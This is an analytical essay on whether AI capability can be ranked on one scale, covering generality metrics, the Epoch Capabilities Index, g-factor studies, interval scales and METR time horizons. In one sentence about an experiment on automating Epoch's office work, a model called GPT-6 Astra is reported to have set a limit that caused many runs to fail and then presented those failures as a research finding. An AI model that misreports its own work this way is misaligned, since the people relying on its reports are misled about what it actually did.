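Alexander concedes that true intelligence probably isn't a total order, and compares his ordinal score to an IQ, which is also a single number for something with many parts. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) instead proposes a partial order that compares agents by their success over regions of increasing complexity in what they sense and respond to. Two agents can be cognitively equivalent, or one can be more specialized than the other or succeed over a wider scope.

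Under this approach, a single hostile environment can't prevent an agent from succeeding in a region. But someone still has to define the regions and decide what counts as success across each one. The paper also argues that an evaluator can measure another agent reliably only if the two share enough inputs and ways of interpreting them. If so, an agent's place in the order may be well defined even when no available evaluator can determine it.

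*Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) treats the generality of an agent's knowledge as how evenly its success is spread. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues argue that evenness should take account of difficulty. Every agent with limited resources fails at some tasks, and failing only at the hardest ones doesn't make it a specialist.

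In one example, two agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. The first gets similar results on all six tasks, but it gets some questions wrong at every level of difficulty, including every question in one subject. The second does well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones, so its results vary much more from task to task. By a measure of evenness that ignored difficulty, the second agent would count as the specialist, even though the first can't do one of the subjects at all.

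Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot an agent's success rate against difficulty. They define capability as the area under this curve and generality as the reciprocal of the curve's spread. Generality is highest when an agent solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Suppose one agent solves every problem up to difficulty 5, and another solves half the problems at every level up to difficulty 10. Both have a capability of 5, but the first is more general.

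One agent can be more general than another without being more capable. On 25 problems about series of letters, one person was more general than a computer program but less capable. On a different benchmark, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Generality here covers only the kinds of problem in the test, so the second result doesn't mean that the programs could do a wider range of things in life.

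The results also depend on how the examiner measures difficulty. An examiner can use features of the problem, such as its size or the memory it requires, or count how many other agents fail it. If the examiner counts failures, an agent's score changes when the comparison group does, which is what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Is simplicity a fair choice?

Every measure of general ability needs a set of tasks and a way of weighting them. For example, the definition of social intelligence in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives no score until someone chooses the environments and the other agents and decides how much each counts. Universal intelligence also depends on such a choice, so this isn't a fault particular to it, and the question is whether weighting tasks by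 their simplicity is better than the alternatives.

There is a reasonable case for a universal scale that weights problems by program length. Intelligence tests for people reflect what their designers think matters, while all the standard models of general-purpose computation can compute the same things. Legg and Hutter therefore think that program length depends less on any culture or species. Weighting all problems equally isn't neutral either. According to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), equal weighting puts the vast majority of the weight on nearly random problems, where there is little to learn.

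*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Weighting by simplicity seems to me a fair default for someone who knows nothing about the tasks ahead. But a hospital choosing a diagnostic system knows a lot about its tasks, and has no reason to give a disease less weight because it takes a longer program to describe.

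Program length works better as a basis for prediction than for ranking. A predictor that starts with a poor reference machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because the data gradually correct its assumptions. The weights in the Legg–Hutter score are fixed before the test begins, so the results cannot correct them. Leike and Hutter show that even AIXI may never recover from a poor reference machine, because it can forever avoid an action that it wrongly expects to be disastrous.

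We could try to keep the scale by using a family of reference machines and ranking agent A above agent B only if A scores higher under every machine in the family, as Sen recommends for weights in general. Suppose each machine has translators of at most c bits to and from a standard machine. Each environment's weight can then rise or fall by a factor of up to 2^c. To be sure that A stays ahead of B, the total of A's weighted leads on the standard machine must be more than 4^c times the total of B's.

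On the first machine, P's lead in the guessing game is worth 0.05 and Q's lead in the maze is worth 0.022, a ratio of 2.3. Even with one-bit translators, the ratio would have to be at least 4 to guarantee that P stays ahead on another machine. With ten-bit translators, it would have to be about a million, and translators between real programming languages are much longer than ten bits. Short translators therefore guarantee an order only when one agent has almost no advantage anywhere.

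## Do today's AI systems and humans fall on one line?

A scale for all possible agents depends on arbitrary choices. But existing AI systems are a small and fairly similar group, and people test them on a tiny part of everything a computer could simulate. Whether one number describes this group well is an empirical question. It does if the system that does best on one test nearly always does best on the others, because the weight given to each test then hardly matters.

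### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is model m's predicted score on benchmark b, from 0 to 1.
- C_m is the capability of model m. The index reports this number on a different scale.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
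- α_b is the slope of benchmark b. If its questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Ho and colleagues set the slope of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, it would predict 17% and 93%.

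A computer chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predictions come as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no test in common can still get comparable numbers, because other models took the tests of both. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (Whether ten points mean the same thing everywhere on the scale is a separate matter.)

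As long as the slopes are positive, a model with a higher capability gets a higher predicted score on every benchmark. Under the formula, each model therefore dominates all those below it, and any crossing of profiles counts as error. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities. They wanted to see how well the simplest version would work, and it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average.

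### How closely do benchmarks agree?

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks directly by their rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 still order many pairs of models differently. If their scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the standard bell-curve model for two related quantities, this rank correlation corresponds to an ordinary correlation of r = 2 sin(π × 0.73/6), or about 0.75. The probability that two randomly chosen models swap places between the benchmarks is then arccos(r)/π, or about 23%, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks. The same calculation gives 20% for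 benchmarks in the same category and 25% for benchmarks in different ones, so changing the subject adds few swaps.

These percentages are for pairs drawn from the whole sample, which includes both weak and strong models. Buyers usually choose among the strongest models, whose scores are closer together, so they should expect more swaps.

Principal component analysis is another way to look for a single dimension. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath math test to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. So the component is close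 to a plain average, as one would expect of a general factor.

If every pair of the 17 benchmarks in the other comparison had a correlation of 0.73, their first component would account for about 75% of the variance. The lower figure is probably partly due to the choice of data, since this analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores. It also estimated missing scores from those of similar models.

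In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this. Psychologists have argued about it ever since. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in 39 language models and 14 benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks had enough shared results to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, from 0.42 to 0.96. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in human tests.

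The very strong general factor among the 19 models doesn't make language models more general than people. The models range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to OpenAI's o1 and other models that reason at length before answering. A human sample with a comparable range might include both small children and professors, and it would also show a very strong general factor.

Krakauer suggests that the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group contains only four models. Three components always account for all the variation among four models, so the first must account for at least a third even if the scores are random. When Krakauer added the models to one growing sample in order of release,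 the first component never accounted for less than 90%. The decline is plausible, but there is too little data to establish it.

### Where models with similar scores differ

Models score high on the second component in Epoch AI's analysis if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and low if they are good at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It is only slightly larger than the second component expected from random data of the same size. But the grouping by company makes chance a less likely explanation, because the analysis did not use information about who made each model.

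Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark results and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. Most of this pattern is arithmetic, though he interprets it as specialization beneath the general factor. Because the first component is close to a plain average, what remains for each model must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly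 −0.25. But the arithmetic doesn't determine which benchmarks remain positively correlated. Hard mathematics was still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming exercises (0.53), which is better evidence of separate skills.

Two models with nearly the same overall score can differ greatly on a single task. Epoch AI's results page *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model an ECI of 152, and an OpenAI model from October 2025 has 151. Claude solved 14% of a set of chess puzzles, while the OpenAI model solved 48%.

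Differences also appear in paid work, which matters more to most buyers than chess puzzles. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the ECI with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani (2026). The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

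The comparison isn't quite fair. The GPT-5.5 tested here was not the Pro version that nearly tied with Fable 5 on the ECI. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50. Fable 5 finished only 218 of the 240 projects before US export controls interrupted the test, but counting the other 22 as failures would still leave its success rate above 14%. Some of the gap between the models is probably real, but the different budgets make it hard to know how much.

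Later results on office work agree better with the index. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the work by the standards they use for employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two points apart on the ECI, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Both did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

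Employees would have had to revise or reject the work on every one of those tasks, so 65% was not enough to automate any of them. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. By November 2026 the highest ECI was in the 170s, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the employee standard either, even though the two lead the index. That month Kan and colleagues judged GPT-6.2 Astra poor at software engineering, although it led their benchmark of professional work.

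So an index built from many tests seems to be a reasonable guide to models' average performance on many other tasks, but it is a much less reliable guide to how well a model will do one particular job.

### Four axes for models and people

The problem gets worse when the comparison includes people. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI, which require working out a rule from a few colored grids, but do no better than chance on the science questions in GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern. The ECI formula can't fit both results, because it implies that whoever has the higher capability should do better on both tests, whatever the tests' difficulties and slopes.

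In September 2026 a separate project extended the index to four axes and treated nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four positive weights, a₁ to a₄:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 for questions with four options. Under this formula, a person can do better than a model on one benchmark and worse on another, because the benchmarks weight the abilities differently. The formula is called compensatory because a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The developers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

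The scores were too sparse to determine the axes on their own. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Non-experts had mostly taken tests that are easy for people, while experts had mostly taken hard ones. Repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes.

The developers therefore added two assumptions. The first is a partial order on the groups of people. Domain experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on all four axes, and a committee must be at least as good as one of its members. The developers imposed no ranking where none seemed obvious, as between top individual performers and committees of experts. The second assumption, which the data can overrule, is that each new release in a family of models improves on the last, and by more if the gap in time is longer.

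The runs still disagreed about the axes with only the first assumption, but agreed when the second was added. With three axes and the same two assumptions, the runs still split into two groups. The table shows how leading models compared with people on the four axes at the end of August 2026. The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
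|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract or visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Probably above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, long programming tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and general knowledge | People ahead, but nobody had tested the leading models |

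The second row depends a lot on breadth of knowledge. The experts averaged 81% on GPQA Diamond and the best model scored 95%, but a person with a doctorate in the field got only 43% on one set of chemistry questions. Every model since 2023 scored above the human groups on this axis, including many that could not do a scientist's job.

The developers tested predictions by hiding each score in turn and estimating it from the others. The four-axis version beat the single index by about 1,000 points on their measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. About 107 of those points came from their two assumptions, based on a comparison with a four-axis version without them. This is strong evidence that one axis isn't enough for models and people together, but weaker evidence about models alone, because the test included the puzzles that are easy for people, where a single axis was bound to do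 badly.

All ten runs of the final version agreed on the axes, but four placed the people differently from the six shown in the table. In those four, the best models were still below average adults at abstract puzzles but close to passing every group of people at agentic work. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so the data couldn't settle whether AI had overtaken the average adult at abstract puzzles. More results from people taking several kinds of test would probably help more than another AI benchmark.

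The first row may also be out of date. The six majority runs projected that models would reach expert level on that axis by spring 2027, but OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, already reports a score of 99.9% for that model on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series. The software company MindStudio points out that Astra used an adapter that older models lacked, so comparing it with them is unfair. This matters less when comparing Astra with people, since there is hardly any room above 99.9%. One nearly perfect score doesn't establish superiority on a whole axis, but the clearest example of people and models crossing over may soon disappear.

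### Why do scores rise together?

Some of the correlation between benchmarks comes from pooling old and new models. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 on one test, and 30 and 20 on another. Two new models score 80 and 90 on the first, and 90 and 80 on the second. Within each generation, the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, but the correlation across all four models is 0.95. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem, because some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025 and others cover only about a year.

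Pooling seems to be only part of the explanation. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date and subtracted that trend. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variation on the five benchmarks, down from 90%. Models that were good for their time on one benchmark were usually good for their time on the others.

Models that score higher across many benchmarks may do so because they are larger. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in results from the Open LLM Leaderboard appears to be a stand-in for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. This statistical model also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method of summarizing benchmark scores.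 On this account, the line mostly orders models by size. Greater size could still raise scores either by improving one ability that all the tasks depend on or by improving many separate abilities at once.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. AI has at times resembled a contingent world, as when AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. It has also resembled a deep one, as when early language models trained only to predict the next word beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

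In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested a third possibility for people. If there are 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws equally on 50 of them chosen at random, two tests will share about 25 and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. Scores can therefore have a general factor even if the mind, or the machine, has no general ability.

These explanations predict different results on tasks that developers have had no reason to train for. If one ability drives performance on all tasks, a model's ECI should predict its score on an unusual test about as well as on a familiar one. It should predict scores on unusual tests much less well if developers are improving many abilities separately. Epoch AI proposes checking this but notes two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tests are unusual. And benchmarks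 on which top models do badly attract attention, so the published ones may exaggerate how often generality fails.

A developer could avoid the first obstacle by training two copies of one model, giving only one extra programming practice, and comparing them on unrelated tasks. The extra practice should raise that copy's scores on those tasks by about as much as their ECI curves predict in a deep world, but barely change them in a contingent world.

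The evidence so far slightly favors the contingent world. Claude's advantage at agentic work didn't bring an equal advantage at mathematics, and the two models with nearly the same ECI were far apart on chess puzzles. Developers also invest heavily in training data for particular industries, which would be strange if general improvement were enough. That investment isn't decisive evidence, though, because the data might also improve models in many other areas.

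How long a single index remains useful depends on why the scores rise together. If one ability lies behind them, they should keep doing so. If they rise together because developers have been working on everything, they could separate as soon as some companies decide to specialize. Epoch AI itself says that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

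The writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. In an essay that Alan Jacobs quotes with approval in The New Atlantis, Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. No scientific evidence supports any such order. The animals aren't all equal either, since zoologists find remarkable differences in how they think. Jacobs adds that dogs read human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools and dogs don't.

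Jacobs accepts that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, and that IQ tests predict life outcomes. He doesn't think this undermines the argument, and he has a point, because a correlation within one species, whose members have similar brains, doesn't show that the same scale extends to other species or to machines. The four-axis results support him, since models and people differ in ways that one axis can't represent, even though the models' scores are strongly correlated.

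Kelly could also argue that more evidence won't settle the comparison. One agent is less likely to dominate another on a longer list of tasks, and on a list of every computable task, no agent dominates any other. Anyone who calls a machine smarter than humans must therefore have left some tasks out or decided how much each one counts, and someone with different interests could reach the opposite conclusion.

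*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity in animals. It argues that there is still a clear gap between chimpanzees and humans, who went to the moon, and that AI systems could open up a similar gap over people despite having limitations of their own.

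Kelly is right that there is no single ladder, but the reply works because some agents can still be compared without one. One agent ranks above another if it does at least as well on every task in an agreed list and better on at least one. By Sen's weaker standard, it only has to come out ahead under every reasonable weighting of the tasks. A chimpanzee that beat people at some memory game would not make us doubt which species is better at medicine or engineering, or which one decides what happens to the other's forests.

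His objection is stronger when people disagree about which tasks matter. Someone worried about losing control of AI might care most about hacking, persuasion and planning, while an employer might care about open-ended office work. A system could be far better than people at the first set of tasks and worse at the second. Each of them can make a meaningful claim, but only about the tasks they have in mind, and "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which tasks those are.

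The comparison also depends on what "humans" means. An average adult, an expert and a committee of experts are very different standards, and on two of the axes in the four-axis index, the answer changed with the standard the models were compared with. The strictest standard uses the best person at each task, and no individual matches it across all of them. A system that beat this standard on every task in a broad list would be smarter than humans however the tasks were weighted. Today's leading models have not done so, since they fall short of Epoch AI's ordinary employees on some everyday tasks.

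## Do equal steps on a capability scale mean equal gains?

The ECI's scale is set by fixing one model at 130 and another at 150, much as thermometer makers used the freezing and boiling points of water. But mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so two thermometers that agree at both points can disagree in between. Similarly, even if an index ranks every model correctly, a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

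### Order, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far we can change the numbers without losing what they tell us.

| Scale | Permitted change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Which item is higher | Places in a race |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | How differences compare | Degrees Celsius |
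| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | How many times larger one item is | Hours |

A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, and both are rises of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, which aren't in a ratio of two to one.

Claims about the speed of progress need at least an interval scale. Suppose a company releases one agent a year:

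| Agent | Year | Test score | Doublings above a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2024 | 20 | 1.00 |
| S | 2025 | 40 | 2.00 |
| T | 2026 | 70 | 2.81 |

Both columns rank the agents in the same order. The company's progress is accelerating when measured by test score, with gains of 20 points and then 30, but slowing when measured in doublings, with gains of 1 and then 0.81. If the scores only establish an order, neither description is better.

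In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that every current measure of AI capability has this problem. A test score is on a ratio scale if we only care about the number of right answers, since 40 right answers are twice as many as 20. But we usually want to know about the ability behind the answers, and nobody thinks a student who gets six questions out of ten right is 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

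### What would justify equal steps

We can check that two steps in length are equal by laying rods end to end. Ability doesn't combine like this, as two average mathematicians don't add up to an excellent one. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that we can sometimes find equal steps without combining anything, by a method called additive conjoint measurement. It needs a result that depends on two factors, such as the agent and the time it has. Suppose R, S and T attempt some tasks with three time limits, and these are their success rates:

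| Agent | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| S | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| T | 45% | 65% | 80% |

S does as well in one hour as R does in two, and T does as well in one hour as S does in two. Replacing R with S therefore makes up for losing the second hour, and so does replacing S with T, so the two replacements are equal steps. This argument uses only which results are higher, lower or equal, so it would still work if we relabeled the five success rates 1 to 5. For these agents, progress was steady when measured by the time it saves.

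The table has to meet several conditions for this to work. The agents must come in the same order at every time limit, and more time must help or hurt them all alike. The table must also pass a test called double cancellation. R in two hours matches S in one, and S in four hours matches T in two. If agents and time limits each contribute a fixed amount, we can write these facts as

R + (2 hours) = S + (1 hour)

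S + (4 hours) = T + (2 hours).

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides gives R + (4 hours) = T + (1 hour). Both results are 45% in the table, as they should be. If R had reached only 40% in four hours, no set of numbers for agents and time limits could have added up correctly.

Luce and Tukey proved that if the conditions hold, and if the factors vary finely enough for changes in one to match changes in the other, the agents' numbers form an interval scale. The conditions fail if two agents' profiles cross, which would often happen if the columns were benchmarks instead of time limits. Even a table that passes every test measures ability by how it trades off against a particular factor, so steps that are equal in hours saved might not be equal in hints saved.

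The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that his field mostly skips this work. Psychologists observe that some people have more of an ability than others and infer that the ability is a quantity, with amounts that can be added and compared. But something can be ordered without being a quantity, so the claim that an ability is a quantity is a hypothesis that could be false.

Michell also points out an odd consequence of getting intervals from item response theory, which Lewis explains with an example. Suppose questions were so precise that every agent passed all those below its level and failed all those above. The results would then show only the order of the agents, not the distances between them. The intervals come from agents' inconsistency near their limits, so they would disappear if the test became perfect. Lewis thinks this may not be fatal, because a success rate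 of 70% contains more information than a pass. But the extra information helps only if the inconsistency reflects ability rather than some other source of error.

### The curve behind the ECI

The ECI formula uses the logistic curve to convert the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into a score on that benchmark. If the benchmark's slope is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% is level with it, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. Lewis's central objection is that these distances come from the assumed curve. On this curve, going from 88% to 98% is a gain of 1.9 units, nearly as much as going from 50% to 88%. On a straight line, it would be about a quarter as much, because the score rises by 10 percentage points rather than 38.

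The data don't show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis notes that each accounted for 86% to 87% of the variation in scores. The two curves differ most near the extremes, where the scores are noisiest.

The formula also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve apart from its position and slope. We could instead assume only that more capable models score higher on each benchmark, as the method of Mokken scaling does. That is much easier to believe, but it only lets us rank the models. We could also assume more, and use only benchmarks with the same slope. One unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 on every question. Lewis accepts that this would be a true interval scale, but it would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which may not rise in step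 with the ability they are meant to test.

Benchmarks also change along with the models, because designers keep replacing easy tests with ones that separate current models from one another and from those expected soon. If AI progress were slowing down but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on new benchmarks would keep rising quickly. The ECI can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but the accuracy of the correction depends on the assumption that all the curves have the same shape.

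The index's spacing is hard to check against anything else, as one of its own comparisons shows. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggested that people noticed the later step less because many other models came out in between, or that the estimates for the oldest models were unreliable. Lewis explains the mismatch by saying that the index never measured impressiveness, and that there may be no fact about the relative sizes of the steps that could make the index wrong.

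### Why time horizons look exponential

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress in hours of human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cites a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model therefore has an even chance of completing tasks that take people that long, though it doesn't necessarily work for that long itself.

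METR estimates the horizon by fitting

P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and α is a slope. If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, a model with a horizon of one hour succeeds at 67% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks.

This is nearly the ECI formula, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. But Epoch AI publishes the capability, while METR publishes h, which grows exponentially when log h rises steadily. A straight line on Epoch AI's chart can therefore be a steep curve on METR's, even if the two organizations agree about the models. Lewis found that a model's horizon doubles with roughly every 6 percentage points it gains on METR's tasks, so the success rate also rises in a roughly straight line.

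Treating minutes as amounts of capability leads to strange conclusions. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is more than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so by this measure Opus 4.6 alone would be a greater advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the horizon grew by 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, compared with 8.2 from one minute to Opus 4.5.

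Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the time people take on tasks. That time rises steeply as tasks get harder for people, and a less able person takes several times as long on all of them. A mathematics student might answer an exam question in an hour that would take most people weeks of study, but we wouldn't conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. When METR used tasks from maintaining its own code, it found that its engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it had hired.

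The choice of people to time affects some claims about horizons much more than others. If METR had timed people who were ten times as fast at everything, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models. At the faster rate, horizons grow tenfold in about a year. So the choice of people could move the date when models reach a one-month horizon by about a year, without changing whether progress has sped up.

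### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, and METR's horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Companies were then starting to release models that reason at length before answering. Lewis thinks the two measures may share a fault, even though they seem to confirm each other. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test reasoning, which the new models are good at. In the ECI's calculations, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones.

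METR's tasks also combine two different groups. The shortest are single steps in software work, while the longer ones need many steps, which magnifies small differences between models. If one agent gets each step right 90% of the time and another 95%, they complete ten steps in a row 35% and 60% of the time, so a gap of 5 percentage points grows to 25. One curve can't fit both groups of tasks well. When Lewis changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

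Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a single set of unusual machine-learning tasks. This fits Lewis's account, because WeirdML does not join a new kind of test onto an old one. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. Lewis accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive, because benchmarks could have become steeper while the index still measured the models correctly. The acceleration may well be real, but two measures with the same possible fault are weaker evidence for it than two independent ones.

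### What survives a change of scale

Some gains can be compared using only the order of the models. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 includes the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, so it is larger on any scale that ranks the three correctly. The gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 don't overlap, so comparing them depends on how far apart the scale places the models.

Even then, some conclusions hold for a wide range of curves. To cancel the 90% acceleration in the ECI, a new scale would have to count each point below the 2024 level as much as 1.9 points above it. Lewis agrees that another reasonable curve would barely change the broad picture, and found a correlation of 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their plain ranks. Sen's approach to weights seems sensible here too. We can say progress has accelerated if it has on every scale we consider reasonable, and otherwise leave the question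 open. Small changes in trend will often fail this test.

Another reply is to use units that have meaning outside the test. Suppose an AI model and a human expert each design experiments on the same research problem, and the model makes as much progress as the expert with 40% of the computing power. Computing power has a true zero and equal units, so we can say that the model uses it 2.5 times as efficiently, however we choose to scale capability.

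The model isn't necessarily 2.5 times as good a scientist. If results improve only slowly with more experiments, saving more than half the computing power may bring only slightly better results. But a laboratory can decide whether to use the model without knowing how much better a scientist it is, because the laboratory pays for computing power and so benefits directly from the saving.

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad for this reason, though they can't be inferred from test results. METR's time horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, while its studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. The horizons are measured in real hours, but an hour on METR's tasks isn't necessarily equivalent to an hour of someone's job.

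### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The spacing of a scale could also have legal consequences. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, including a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Suppose such a regulator also ruled that no company may improve its models by more this year than it did last year. The company that made R, S and T would break the rule if improvement were measured by test score, but not if it were measured in doublings. The rule would therefore have to specify a scale, and companies would have good reason to argue about which one.

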